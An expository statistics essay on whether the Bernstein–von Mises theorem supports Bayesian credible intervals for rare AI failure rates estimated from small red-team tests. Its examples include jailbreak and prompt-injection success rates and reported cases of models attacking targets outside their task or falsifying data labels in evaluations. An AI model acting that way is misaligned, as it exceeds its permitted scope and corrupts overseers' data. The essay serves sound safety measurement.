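# Does the Bernstein–von Mises theorem justify Bayesian credible intervals for rare AI failure rates measured by small red-team tests?

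## Failure rates, red-team samples and two kinds of interval

In a red-team test, people, or programs working for them, try to make an AI system misbehave so that its developer can find weaknesses before someone else does. The misbehaviour may be a harmful answer, or a jailbreak, in which an adversarial prompt gets a model to help with something it was trained to refuse. It may also be an unsafe action by an agent, which is a model that can run code, browse or send messages. Testers repeat the attempt many times and count the attempts and the failures. From these counts, an evaluator tries to infer the failure rate, which is the probability that one attempt produces a failure, and an interval that expresses the uncertainty about it.

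A common way to get that interval is the Bayesian method, in which the evaluator starts with a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, updates it on the results, and reports a range that holds a chosen share of the updated probability, such as 95%. Ranges built this way don't necessarily contain the true rate in 95% of tests. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem, a classical result in mathematical statistics, gives conditions under which they approximately do, given enough data. But well-trained models fail rarely, so a small red-team test may not provide enough data for that approximation to be accurate.

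### What evaluators count, and how often they try

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) divides a jailbreak attempt into three parts. An attacker turns a harmful query into an adversarial prompt, the model under attack responds, and a judge scores the response to decide whether the attack worked. The judge, or grader, may be a person, a program or another model. Many tests have no live attacker. Evaluators often take a fixed set of prompts and mark each output as harmful or not harmful, as Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*. In both kinds of test, each attempt yields a pass or a failure.

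The measured failure rate can depend heavily on what counts as one attempt. Anthropic's system card (the safety report that accompanies a model's release) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives results for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent will read. An automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Without the company's injection detectors, 9.26% of the attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, and the attacker succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. The same test therefore gives two correct failure rates, about 9% per attempt and 78% per scenario.

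Published red-team tests range from about a hundred attempts to tens of thousands. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is unusually useful because it gives both counts and denominators, including some from two outside testers, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Apollo Research. The table lists several of its results alongside two from Anthropic's card.

| Test | Failure counted | Failures | Attempts | Observed rate | Source |
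|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, simulated hacking challenge, rules silent on internet use | Attack on a target outside the task | 60 | 499 | 12.0% | OpenAI |
| Same challenge, rules more explicitly against internet use | Same | 2 | 500 | 0.4% | OpenAI |
| Apollo Research, simulated research task, GPT-5.6 Sol | Falsified data labels | 36 | 100 | 36% | OpenAI |
| Same task, GPT-6 Astra | Same | 17 | 10,000 | 0.17% | OpenAI |
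| Same task and model, prompt explains the harm of bad data | Same | 0 | 20,000 | 0% | OpenAI |
| Replayed internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra | Flag for serious misaligned behaviour | 34 | 54,218 | 0.063% | OpenAI |
| Prompt injection, Fable 5.1 answering directly | Successful attack | 4 | 5,471 | 0.07% | Anthropic |
| Same benchmark, an older model answering in its place | Same | 1 | 1,653 | 0.06% | Anthropic |

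Other tests are smaller. Anthropic's evaluation of malicious computer use has 112 tasks, and Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71% of them, failing on 16. Its test of malicious coding requests has 61 prompts, each run ten times. Cost is one reason such tests are small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that specialised benchmarks with expert labels often have only tens to hundreds of examples per task. One such set, of 510 legal contracts, cost an estimated $2 million to annotate.

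An evaluator can run a couple of thousand attempts and observe no failures. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied a small model fine-tuned to compare secret tokens safely and typically found no failures in 2,000 rollouts (complete runs of the model). They also cite an evaluation by Schoen and colleagues that found none in 2,800.

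### The pass/fail model and its posterior

Here n is the budget, x is the number of failures and θ is the failure rate. The standard model treats the attempts as independent flips of one biased coin. It assumes that no attempt affects another, that all attempts share the same θ, that the grader is right, and that this θ is the rate people care about. Together these assumptions form the model premise. There is obvious reason to doubt it for Anthropic's ten runs of each prompt, but the mathematics is easiest to learn if we assume it holds.

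Under it, the probability of exactly x failures is binomial:

P(x | θ) = C(n, x) θˣ (1−θ)ⁿ⁻ˣ

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose which x of the n attempts fail. The average count over many such tests is nθ, the expected failures, written λ.

A Bayesian also needs a prior, a distribution over θ that stands for what the evaluator believes before the test. The convenient choice is a Beta distribution, a family on the range from 0 to 1 with two positive parameters a and b and a density proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1−θ)ᵇ⁻¹. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density by the probability of the data. C(n, x) does not involve θ, so it drops out when the result is rescaled to a total probability of 1, and what remains is proportional to

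θᵃ⁺ˣ⁻¹ (1−θ)ᵇ⁺ⁿ⁻ˣ⁻¹.

This is again a Beta density, so the posterior, the distribution over θ after the update, is Beta(a+x, b+n−x). Its mean is (a+x)/(a+b+n), as if the evaluator had already recorded a failures and b passes before the test.

Evaluators with no strong opinion usually pick one of two priors. The uniform prior, Beta(1,1), gives every failure rate the same density and adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary pass. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(1/2,1/2), adds half of each. Its density is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how much information one attempt provides about θ and equals 1/(θ(1−θ)) for a pass/fail test. This construction gives the same prior beliefs whether the evaluator works with the failure rate, its logarithm or the odds of failure. The uniform prior lacks that property, since a density that is flat in θ is far from flat in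 log θ.

Neither prior is neutral about rare failures. The uniform prior puts 1% of its probability on rates below 1%, while the Jeffreys prior puts about 6.4% there. Both have a mean of one half, which is an odd expectation for a model that has had months of safety training. This hardly matters when the data contain many failures.

### Ninety-five per cent of what?

A credible interval is any range that holds a stated share of the posterior probability. The usual version is equal-tailed. For the uniform prior, *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) defines the equal-tailed 95% interval as the range from the 2.5% quantile to the 97.5% quantile of the Beta posterior.

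A confidence interval starts from the other end. Here θ is fixed and unknown, and the data are random. The statistician looks for a rule that assigns an interval I(x) to every possible count x, such that the interval contains θ with probability of at least 95% whatever θ may be. The quantity under control is the coverage, the share of repeated tests, at one fixed true rate, whose interval contains that rate:

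C(θ) = the sum of P(x | θ) over every x whose interval I(x) contains θ.

The Clopper–Pearson interval is the cautious choice for pass/fail data. If a test finds x failures, the interval's upper end is the failure rate at which x or fewer failures would have a 2.5% probability, and its lower end is the rate at which x or more would. When attempts are independent, its coverage never drops below 95% but is often higher, which Bowyer and colleagues criticize because it makes the intervals wider than necessary.

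Bayesian intervals have a coverage too, but a 95% credible interval need not have 95% coverage. Suppose an evaluator is convinced that failures occur about once in 10,000 attempts and adopts the prior Beta(1, 9999), but the true rate is 1%. A typical test of 100 attempts then produces one failure, and the 95% credible interval ends near 0.055%, far below the true rate. The interval would reach 1% only if about eighty of the 100 attempts failed, so its coverage at this true rate is practically zero. Yet each possible interval contains 95% of its posterior probability, and the evaluator has applied Bayes' rule correctly. The 95% describes the evaluator's beliefs given one data set, and those beliefs are wrong because the prior put the failure rate far too low.

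There is a link between the two numbers all the same. Let π(θ) be the prior density and P(x) the overall probability of the count x under that prior. Then

∫ C(θ) π(θ) dθ = Σₓ P(x) · P(θ in I(x) | x) = 0.95.

If true failure rates were drawn at random from the evaluator's prior, the 95% credible intervals would contain them 95% of the time. This holds for every prior and every budget, however small. But the 95% is an average over the prior, so coverage can be poor at some failure rates if it is high enough at others.

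Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true rates from a uniform distribution and generated 200 data sets for each rate at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions. Many evaluators use the central limit theorem (CLT) interval, which is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This interval did badly. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The Bayesian interval with a uniform prior did well, but it was almost bound to on average, because the true rates came from that same uniform distribution. They also tried other distributions in an appendix. The main experiment is strong evidence against the CLT interval at small sample sizes, but weak evidence about how the Bayesian interval behaves when failures are rare, because only about one in a hundred uniform draws falls below 1%.

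The stopping rule can also change an interval's coverage without changing the posterior. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* presents an evaluation tool that keeps sampling where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise enough. For the simple pass/fail model, the posterior after 2 failures in 500 attempts is the same whether the evaluator fixed the budget of 500 in advance or stopped there because the results looked precise. Coverage depends on all the results that might have occurred, and a different stopping rule makes different results possible.

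### The upper bound, and who wants coverage

A safety claim usually needs only an upper bound, a value U that the failure rate is likely to be below, because the concern is that the rate is too high. The 95% upper credible bound is the 95% quantile of the posterior, which leaves 5% of the probability above it. The upper end of an equal-tailed 95% interval leaves only 2.5% above it, so it is a 97.5% upper bound. When a report gives only this two-sided interval, its upper end is therefore a slightly more cautious limit on the failure rate than the 95% label suggests.

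A regulator might approve a model only if the 95% upper bound U on its failure rate falls below a threshold T. If the model's true rate θ is T or more, approval requires U < T ≤ θ, so the bound must have missed the true rate. A bound with at least 95% coverage misses in at most 5% of tests, so every such model has at most a 5% chance of approval per test, whichever models developers tend to submit. The same reasoning suits a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, when its reader has no reason to share the writer's prior. The writer is often the developer, who gains from a favourable prior.

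A Bayesian can fairly reply that coverage limits the share of unsafe models that win approval, whereas the public presumably cares about the share of approved models that are unsafe, which is a question about posterior probability. A regulator also has one model and one data set, not an endless series of repeated tests. Both points are sound, but the posterior answers the public's question correctly only if the prior matches the real distribution of failure rates among models that come up for approval. Nobody currently knows that distribution, and it changes with each generation of models. Coverage is a weaker guarantee, but a regulator can check it without trusting anyone's prior. A credible bound that also had the right coverage would settle the dispute, which is why the Bernstein–von Mises theorem is attractive.

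### Fifty failures in 500 attempts

With a moderate number of failures, the choice between a uniform and a Jeffreys prior makes little difference. For example, if a model fails in 50 of 500 attempts, an observed rate of 10%, the uniform prior gives the posterior Beta(51, 451) and the Jeffreys prior gives Beta(50.5, 450.5).

| Method | 95% two-sided interval | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 7.7% to 12.9% | 12.5% |
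| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 7.6% to 12.9% | 12.4% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 7.5% to 13.0% | 12.5% |
| Central limit theorem | 7.4% to 12.6% | 12.2% |

The differences are too small to affect any sensible decision. The intervals agree closely because the Clopper–Pearson limits are themselves quantiles of Beta distributions, Beta(50, 451) for the lower limit and Beta(51, 450) for the upper. The uniform-prior posterior adds one imaginary failure to the first distribution or one imaginary pass to the second, which is negligible beside 50 real failures and 450 real passes.

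One imaginary failure matters more when there are few real ones. The UK AISI's second test of GPT-6 Astra had the same budget of 500 attempts and found 2 failures. Do the Bayesian and frequentist intervals still agree for that test, or for one that finds no failures?

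## What the Bernstein–von Mises theorem says and requires

The close agreement after 50 failures in 500 attempts illustrates the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. For a fixed failure rate, as the number of attempts grows, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the observed rate, and the prior has less and less effect. Evaluators who start with different priors therefore end up with almost the same interval, which is also almost the interval a frequentist would report. The theorem makes this precise and gives the conditions under which it happens.

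### The statement

In a posterior, θ ranges over all possible failure rates, so the true rate needs a symbol of its own, θ₀. Let θ̂ be an efficient estimate of it, which means roughly that no well-behaved estimate has a smaller variance in large samples. For a pass/fail test, θ̂ is simply the observed rate x/n. Let I(θ₀) be the Fisher information at the true rate. In the form that Kleijn and van der Vaart use, the theorem is

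sup over B of | P(θ in B | data) − N(θ̂, 1/(n I(θ₀)))(B) | → 0 as n → ∞.

Here B is any set of failure rates, and N(m, v)(B) is the probability of B under a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. The expression on the left is the total variation distance between the posterior and the normal distribution, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If the distance is 0.01, the posterior and normal probabilities of any range of failure rates differ by at most one percentage point.

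Both distributions shrink towards a spike at θ₀ as data accumulate, so showing only that both end up near θ₀ would be trivial. Total variation distance does not change when θ is rescaled, so it compares the shapes of the two curves however narrow they become. The distance depends on the data, which are random, so the arrow means that the probability of the distance exceeding any positive threshold goes to zero.

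For a pass/fail test, the variance 1/(n I(θ₀)) is θ₀(1−θ₀)/n. With a true rate θ₀ of 35% and n = 10,000 attempts, the limiting normal distribution has a standard deviation of about half a percentage point.

### From Laplace to Le Cam

Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the pass/fail case in 1774. *Early Highlights in the History of the Bernstein-von Mises Theorem* (Fischer, 2025) recounts that he used only the uniform prior and offered the normal curve as an approximation for large numbers of trials, without a strict limit theorem. In 1843, Antoine Augustin Cournot gave a plausibility argument, but no proof, that the choice of prior would matter little after many trials because only the prior's values near the observed frequency count.

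Sergei Bernstein proved the theorem for a general prior in lectures at Kharkov, which a students' association issued as a lithograph in 1917. Few people outside Russia knew of his proof. Richard von Mises published another in 1919 that also covered tests with more than two outcomes. Bernstein taught Jerzy Neyman, who later invented the confidence interval and supervised Lucien Le Cam's thesis. In that thesis, in 1953, Le Cam extended the theorem from counts to smooth statistical models in general. Le Cam apparently also named the theorem, though Fischer thinks "Laplace–Le Cam theorem" would fit at least as well.

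Joseph Doob's theorem, the subject of a 1948 lecture in Lyon (Locker, 2009, *Doob at Lyon*), is different from the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. Some accounts, including *A Bernstein-von Mises Theorem for Generalized Fiducial Distributions* (2024), nevertheless credit him with the first formal proof of Bernstein–von Mises. Miller (2018), in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, explains that Doob's theorem guarantees only consistency, meaning that the posterior eventually concentrates around the true value. It does not guarantee that the posterior becomes normal or that credible intervals have the right coverage. Consistency can also fail for a set of true values with prior probability zero, and the theorem provides no way to tell whether a particular value is in that set. Consistency alone could not justify a 95% interval, because an interval can get closer and closer to the true rate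 and still miss it far more than 5% of the time.

### The conditions, applied to a pass/fail test

The commonly used version of the theorem comes from Aad van der Vaart's 1998 textbook, and *On Consistent Bayesian Inference from Synthetic Data* (2023) lists its conditions. For a pass/fail test, most of them reduce to requiring that the true rate is neither 0 nor 1.

The theorem requires the observations to be independent draws from one distribution in the model. This is the coin-flip assumption of the pass/fail model, and Bowyer and colleagues note that evaluators commonly make it about benchmark questions. The theorem provides no way to test the assumption.

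The model must be smooth near θ₀. Older statements of the theorem, such as the one in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, require the log-probability to have two continuous derivatives. In 1970 Le Cam replaced this with a weaker condition, differentiability in quadratic mean. It requires the square root of each outcome's probability to be nearly linear in θ near θ₀, so that the squared errors, summed over all outcomes, are negligible compared with the squared change in θ. A pass/fail test has two outcomes, so the square roots are √θ and √(1−θ), which are both smooth between 0 and 1. The condition fails at θ = 0, where the slope of √θ is infinite.

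The Fisher information must be finite and greater than zero. It is the average square of the score, which is the slope of the log-probability of an outcome as θ changes. A failure has probability θ and score 1/θ, while a pass has probability 1−θ and score −1/(1−θ). Hence

I(θ) = θ · 1/θ² + (1−θ) · 1/(1−θ)² = 1/θ + 1/(1−θ) = 1/(θ(1−θ)).

The Fisher information from one attempt is smallest at θ = 1/2, where it equals 4, so it is never zero. It is 4.4 at a failure rate of 35% and about 1,001 at 0.1%. An attempt gives more information when failures are rare because Fisher information concerns absolute distances. Estimates of a 0.1% rate scatter over fewer percentage points than estimates of a 35% rate from the same number of attempts, although the scatter is far larger as a fraction of the rate. At θ = 0 the information is infinite, and the limiting normal curve would have no width.

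The true rate must also lie strictly between 0 and 1, an interior point of the range of possible rates. A normal curve extends on both sides of its centre, but if the true rate is zero, the posterior can extend only above it. A rate of one in a million meets this condition just as a rate of 35% does.

The theorem also requires tests that can distinguish θ₀ from other rates. A test here is a rule that accepts or rejects θ₀ based on the data. For every distance ε, there must be a sequence of such rules whose two error probabilities go to zero as the number of attempts n grows. The errors are rejecting θ₀ when it is true and accepting it when the true rate is at least ε away. In a pass/fail red-team test, one can reject θ₀ whenever the observed rate differs from it by more than ε/2. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses the variance to limit the chance of a large deviation, then keeps both error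 probabilities to at most 1/(nε²), or 1% when ε = 0.1 and n = 10,000. The condition would fail if a grader caught an unknown share of the failures and the evaluator tried to estimate that share along with the failure rate, because the counts depend only on the product of the two and no amount of data could separate them.

Finally, the prior must have a density that is continuous and positive at θ₀. The uniform and Jeffreys priors satisfy this at every rate strictly between 0 and 1. A prior that rules out all rates above 1% does not satisfy it at 2%, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability from zero. A badly mistaken prior can still meet the condition. The prior Beta(1, 9999), whose 95% interval almost never contained a true rate of 1% after 100 attempts, has a tiny but positive density at that rate. The interval's coverage at that rate rises to about 83% with a million attempts and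 about 94% with ten million. Under the theorem, data will eventually overcome such a prior, but this is little help to an evaluator who can run only 500 attempts.

### Why the curve is normal and the prior drops out

Bernstein's proof for the pass/fail case is short enough to follow in outline. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability of x failures, viewed as a function of θ:

ℓ(θ) = x log θ + (n−x) log(1−θ) + constant.

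Its slope, x/θ − (n−x)/(1−θ), is zero at θ̂ = x/n, where the curve has its peak. The second derivative there is −n/(θ̂(1−θ̂)), which is −n times the Fisher information at θ̂. A Taylor expansion to second order therefore gives, for a rate at a small distance δ from the peak,

ℓ(θ̂+δ) ≈ ℓ(θ̂) − δ²/(2s²), where s² = θ̂(1−θ̂)/n.

Exponentiating this gives a likelihood proportional to exp(−δ²/(2s²)), a normal curve with mean θ̂ and variance s². The theorem's variance uses θ₀ instead of θ̂, but θ̂ approaches θ₀ as n grows.

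The size of the next term in the expansion shows how good the approximation is. At a distance of z standard deviations from the peak, so that δ = zs, the cubic term is

z³ (1−2θ̂) / (3 √(n θ̂(1−θ̂))).

For any fixed failure rate, the cubic term in the Taylor expansion of the log-likelihood around the observed rate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of attempts and the distance from the observed rate is held at z standard errors. With an observed rate of 35% and z = 2, this term raises the likelihood by about 18% after 100 attempts and by less than 2% after 10,000.

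The posterior density is the likelihood times the prior density π(θ), divided by the integral of that product over all rates. Nearly all of the likelihood lies within a few standard deviations of θ̂. Since the standard deviation s shrinks like 1/√n, this range narrows as n grows, and a continuous prior density becomes almost constant across it. The prior is then approximately π(θ̂) in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels, provided π(θ̂) is not zero. For example, the Beta(2,2) prior adds two imaginary failures and two imaginary passes. Near 35%, its density changes by about 6% over one standard deviation when n is 100, and by about 0.6% when n is 10,000.

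The last step is to show that rates far from x/n do not affect the result. Bernstein drew a window around x/n whose half-width shrinks like n^(−5/12), slightly more slowly than s. As n grows, the window therefore spans more and more standard deviations, but it is still narrow enough for the cubic term to vanish throughout. The likelihood falls steadily on either side of its peak, so outside the window it is never higher than at the edge, where it is already negligible. Bernstein assumed a bounded prior density here, which later versions of the theorem do not need. As Fischer points out, the expansion also depends on the observed rate staying away from 0 and 1, which Bernstein ensured by assuming that x/n tends to a limit strictly between them.

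The theorem works well when failures are common. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) plots the posterior for a pass/fail process with a true rate of 0.35 and a Beta(2,2) prior. After one observation the posterior looks much like the prior, and after 10,000 it coincides with the normal curve. The table gives the corresponding 95% intervals when the observed rate is exactly 35%.

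| Attempts | Failures | Normal curve | Posterior, uniform prior | Posterior, Beta(2,2) prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 14% to 56% | 18% to 57% | 20% to 57% |
| 100 | 35 | 26% to 44% | 26% to 45% | 27% to 45% |
| 10,000 | 3,500 | 34.1% to 35.9% | 34.1% to 35.9% | 34.1% to 35.9% |

### From the posterior to coverage

Coverage concerns repeated tests, so it needs a further step. Once the posterior is close to the normal curve, its 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles are close to θ̂ − 1.96s and θ̂ + 1.96s. The equal-tailed interval then contains θ₀ whenever θ̂ is within about 1.96s of θ₀. By the central limit theorem, θ̂ varies from test to test approximately as a normal variable around θ₀, with variance θ₀(1−θ₀)/n. Since s² approaches the same variance, the interval contains θ₀ in about 95% of tests.

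*Bayesian nonparametric statistics, St-Flour lecture notes* (2024) draws this conclusion for intervals between two posterior quantiles. By the same reasoning, the coverage of the 95% upper credible bound also tends to 95%. For example, with a true rate of 35%, 100 attempts and a uniform prior, the 95% interval contains the true rate when the number of failures is between 26 and 44, which happens in about 95% of tests.

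The conclusion does not extend to every set that holds 95% of the posterior probability. Suppose an evaluator always excludes a range around 35% that holds 5% of the posterior and reports the rest. Each reported set is a valid 95% credible set, but if the true rate is 35%, none of them contains it. The theorem supports the ordinary interval because its ends are quantiles, which move with the estimate.

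The limiting interval, θ̂ ± 1.96s, is the central limit theorem interval, which did worse than the uniform-prior interval in the experiment by Bowyer and colleagues. The uniform-prior interval therefore cannot perform well in small samples because it is close to the normal limit, and an evaluator who wants to defend it at those sample sizes needs an argument other than this theorem.

### Three premises and a conclusion

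An evaluator who cites the theorem in support of a red-team interval relies on the following argument.

1. Regularity premise: the true failure rate lies strictly between 0 and 1, and the prior density is positive and continuous there.
2. Sample-size premise: the budget is large enough, at the true rate, for the limit to be a good approximation.
3. Model premise: the attempts are independent and share one failure rate, the grader marks them correctly, and that rate is the one of interest.

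Conclusion: the equal-tailed 95% credible interval contains the true failure rate in about 95% of repeated tests.

The argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion follows from its three premises. If any premise fails, the interval may still have good coverage, but the theorem is no longer the reason for it.

The regularity premise is the easiest to satisfy, since the evaluator chooses the prior and the other conditions fail only if the true rate is exactly 0 or 1. The model premise is much harder to satisfy. It includes independence and a common rate, which the theorem requires, as well as correct grading and relevance, which lie outside the theorem but connect θ to the behaviour that people worry about. When grading or relevance fails, a larger test only narrows the interval around the wrong number.

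The theorem gives no help with the sample-size premise because it holds the true rate fixed while n grows. For each rate, the approximation is good beyond some number of attempts, but that number may differ from rate to rate, and no single number is enough for all of them. With 500 attempts, a uniform prior and no failures, the lower end of the equal-tailed 95% interval is about 0.005%, and every failure raises it. If the model's true rate is one in 100,000, the whole interval therefore lies above it in every possible test. Coverage at that rate is zero, although the error is on the cautious side. A million attempts would raise coverage at that rate to about 96%, but coverage would still be zero for all rates below about one in 40 million.

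A single number of tests can be enough to make the theorem's normal approximation accurate across a whole range of failure rates if the range excludes values near 0 and 1, for example from 5% to 95%. In a later textbook version of the proof, Bernstein assumed fixed limits of this kind on the observed rate. *Improved dimension dependence in the Bernstein-von Mises Theorem* (Katsevich, 2024) gives an explicit error bound that grows as the smallest true probability shrinks. Red-team tests of well-trained models measure failure rates near 0, which such limits exclude.

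An evaluator therefore has to know roughly what the failure rate is to know whether the test was large enough to measure it. This circularity is harmless after 50 failures in 500 attempts, because the plausible rates run from about 7% to 13% and 500 attempts are plenty for any of them. After the 2 failures in 500 that the UK AISI found, the plausible rates span more than a factor of ten, and the evaluator cannot tell from the number of attempts alone whether the test was large enough.

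## Why expected failures, not attempts, make a sample large

The UK AISI's test had 2 failures in 500 attempts, and the earlier example had 50 in 500. The normal approximation is good for only the second, because it has more expected failures, λ = nθ. When failures are rare, the approximation's error depends on λ and hardly at all on n, so the approximation can be worse for a test with a hundred times as many attempts if that test has fewer expected failures.

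### The error in the normal curve

The normal curve comes from a second-order expansion of the log-likelihood, so its leading error is the third-order term. At the observed rate θ̂ = x/n, the third derivative is

ℓ‴(θ̂) = 2x/θ̂³ − 2(n−x)/(1−θ̂)³ = 2n(1−2θ̂) / (θ̂²(1−θ̂)²).

Multiplying this by one sixth of the cubed distance, at a distance of z standard errors, gives the cubic term from Bernstein's proof, z³(1−2θ̂)/(3√(nθ̂(1−θ̂))). When θ̂ is small, 1−2θ̂ and 1−θ̂ are both close to 1, which leaves

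z³ / (3√(nθ̂)) = z³ / (3√x).

The relative error of the normal approximation depends on the number of attempts n only through the number of failures x. Since x is about nθ, the error is of order 1/√(nθ), or 1/√λ, where λ is the expected number of failures. For this purpose, 10,000 attempts at a failure rate of 0.05% are no larger a sample than 500 attempts at 1%, because both have five expected failures.

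For a rare failure, the standard error of the observed rate is about √(θ/n), which is the true rate θ divided by √λ. A rate of zero is therefore about √λ standard errors below the true rate. With λ = 2,500, that is 50 standard errors, and the normal curve has no noticeable probability below zero. With λ = 5, it is 2.2 standard errors, so a noticeable part of the curve's left tail falls below zero. The likelihood has to fall to zero at θ = 0, but it can decline slowly on the right. After 5 failures in 500 attempts, the likelihood is about twice the normal curve's value at two standard errors above the peak, and about 1% of it at two standard errors below.

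The posterior is lopsided in the same way. Its skewness is the average cubed deviation from the mean, measured in standard deviations, which is zero for a normal distribution. Under the uniform prior the posterior is Beta(x+1, n−x+1). When failures are a small share of the attempts, its skewness is close to 2/√(x+1), so halving it takes about four times as many failures. The table compares exact intervals under the uniform prior with the normal approximation, θ̂ ± 1.96 standard errors.

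| Failures | Attempts | Skewness | Exact 95% interval | Normal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 1.14 | 0.12% to 1.43% | −0.15% to 0.95% |
| 5 | 500 | 0.80 | 0.44% to 2.31% | 0.13% to 1.87% |
| 5 | 5,000 | 0.81 | 0.044% to 0.233% | 0.012% to 0.188% |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.82 | 0.0022% to 0.0117% | 0.0006% to 0.0094% |
| 50 | 5,000 | 0.28 | 0.76% to 1.32% | 0.72% to 1.28% |

Across the three tests with 5 failures, the number of attempts grows by a factor of 200 and the intervals move down, but relative to the observed rate they are almost identical. Without extra failures, extra attempts lower the estimated rate but don't make the estimate more precise relative to that rate or bring the posterior closer to normal.

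The upper end of the interval matters most for a safety claim, and the normal curve puts it too low, which understates the risk. With 5 failures in 500 attempts, the normal curve's 95% interval ends at about 1.9%, while the exact posterior's ends at about 2.3%. The exact posterior has about 9% of its probability above 1.87%, compared with 2.5% for the normal curve. When failures are rare, the gap between the two upper ends, multiplied by the number of attempts, is close to two failures at almost any failure count. That error is serious when the upper end is 12 failures but trivial when it is 550.

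Statisticians often apply the normal approximation to the log-odds of failure, log(θ/(1−θ)), which can take any value and so has no boundary at zero. For small θ, this change of scale roughly halves the cubic term and reverses its sign, but the term still shrinks only like 1/√x. At 5 failures in 500, the approximation gives an interval from 0.54% to 2.6%, with an upper end that is now too high. For a safety claim, overestimating the upper end is better than underestimating it, but the error is not much smaller.

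The normal curve matters because it is the theorem's only link between the posterior and coverage. It isn't needed to compute the interval, since any statistics package will return exact Beta quantiles.

### When the budget grows and the failures don't

Suppose testers raise the budget in step with the model's safety, so that n grows and θ₀ shrinks while the expected failures nθ₀ stay at, say, 5. In this Poisson limit, the count x tends to a Poisson distribution with mean 5, in which the probability of x failures is e⁻⁵5ˣ/x!. The posterior for λ = nθ also settles down. Under a Beta(a, b) prior, substituting θ = λ/n into the Beta density gives something proportional to

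λ^(x+a−1) (1 − λ/n)^(n+b−x−1).

As n grows with x and b fixed, the second factor tends to e^(−λ). The limiting density is therefore proportional to λ^(x+a−1)e^(−λ), so the limiting distribution is Gamma(x+a, 1). Its mean and variance are both x+a and its skewness is 2/√(x+a), none of which depend on n. With 5 failures and a uniform prior, the posterior for λ tends to Gamma(6, 1), which has a skewness of 0.82. A million more attempts at a proportionately lower failure rate would not change that shape.

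Under the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the posterior becomes normal and the prior stops mattering, but neither happens in the Poisson limit. The prior's parameter b drops out, but a remains because it acts as a count of imaginary failures, and five real failures are too few to make it negligible. With 5 failures, the upper end of the 95% interval for λ is 11.7 under the uniform prior (a = 1) and 11.0 under the Jeffreys prior (a = 1/2). Running more tests doesn't close this gap of about 6% if the number of failures stays at five. With 50 failures, the gap is about 1%.

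This doesn't contradict the theorem, which holds the true rate fixed as n grows. However large n is, a true rate of 5/n gives only 5 expected failures, and the approximation is as poor as it was with 500 attempts at 1%. The error goes to zero at each fixed rate, but the worst error over all rates does not, so the convergence is non-uniform. Requiring nθ to exceed some threshold limits the worst error for rates up to one half, which no threshold on n alone can do. That limit doesn't shrink as n grows, so lowering it requires a higher threshold on nθ.

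Red-team testing tends to add attempts without adding expected failures, and the theorem gives no help in that case. Apollo Research's simulated research task produced 36 failures in 100 attempts with GPT-5.6 Sol, and 17 in 10,000 with its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Under the uniform prior, the skewness of the posterior rose from 0.11 to 0.47. The later test gives far more information about how low the failure rate is, but for the theorem's purposes it is the smaller sample because it produced fewer failures.

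Frequentist work supports the same conclusion. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (Wang, 2020) studies logistic regression, which predicts the probability of an event from other variables, when that probability falls towards zero as the data grow. The variance of the estimates then shrinks in proportion to one over the number of events, rather than one over the number of observations as in the classical theory. Wang also proves that, in large samples, an analyst can discard most of the non-events without losing precision, as long as those kept still far outnumber the events. Most of the non-events, here the passes, therefore carry little of the information. The analyst must still record what share was kept, or the estimated event rate will be wrong.

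Wang's estimates are normal in the limit because he assumed that the expected number of events goes to infinity even as their probability goes to zero. *Distributed Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (2023) makes the same assumption. This is reasonable for the large data sets that both papers address, where events are a tiny share of the records but still numerous. The Poisson limit better describes a red-team test with two failures.

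### How many failures are enough?

Knowing that the error scales as 1/√λ is not enough to calculate its size, which also depends on a constant factor. Several recent results bound the error at a finite sample size, but they differ in how much information they give about that constant.

Katsevich treats a test with d+1 possible outcomes, the rarest of which has true probability θ_min. With high probability over the data, the total variation distance between the posterior and the theorem's normal distribution is at most of order

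√(d²/(nθ_min)),

plus terms for the prior. The best earlier bound had d³ where this one has d². A pass/fail test has two outcomes, so d = 1, and θ_min is the failure rate itself whenever failures are the less common outcome. The bound is then of order 1/√(nθ), in agreement with the cubic term. If a grader sorts outputs into passes and four kinds of failure, d is 4 and the rarest kind sets θ_min. A finer breakdown of the same results can therefore turn an adequate sample into an inadequate one.

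This bound doesn't give evaluators a cut-off, because its constants are unspecified. The bound falls to 0.05 at 400 expected failures if the constant is 1, but at 40,000 if it is 10. The result also applies only once nθ_min exceeds another unspecified constant. Because it is an upper bound, the true distance could be much smaller. Katsevich leaves open whether a lower bound of the same size holds.

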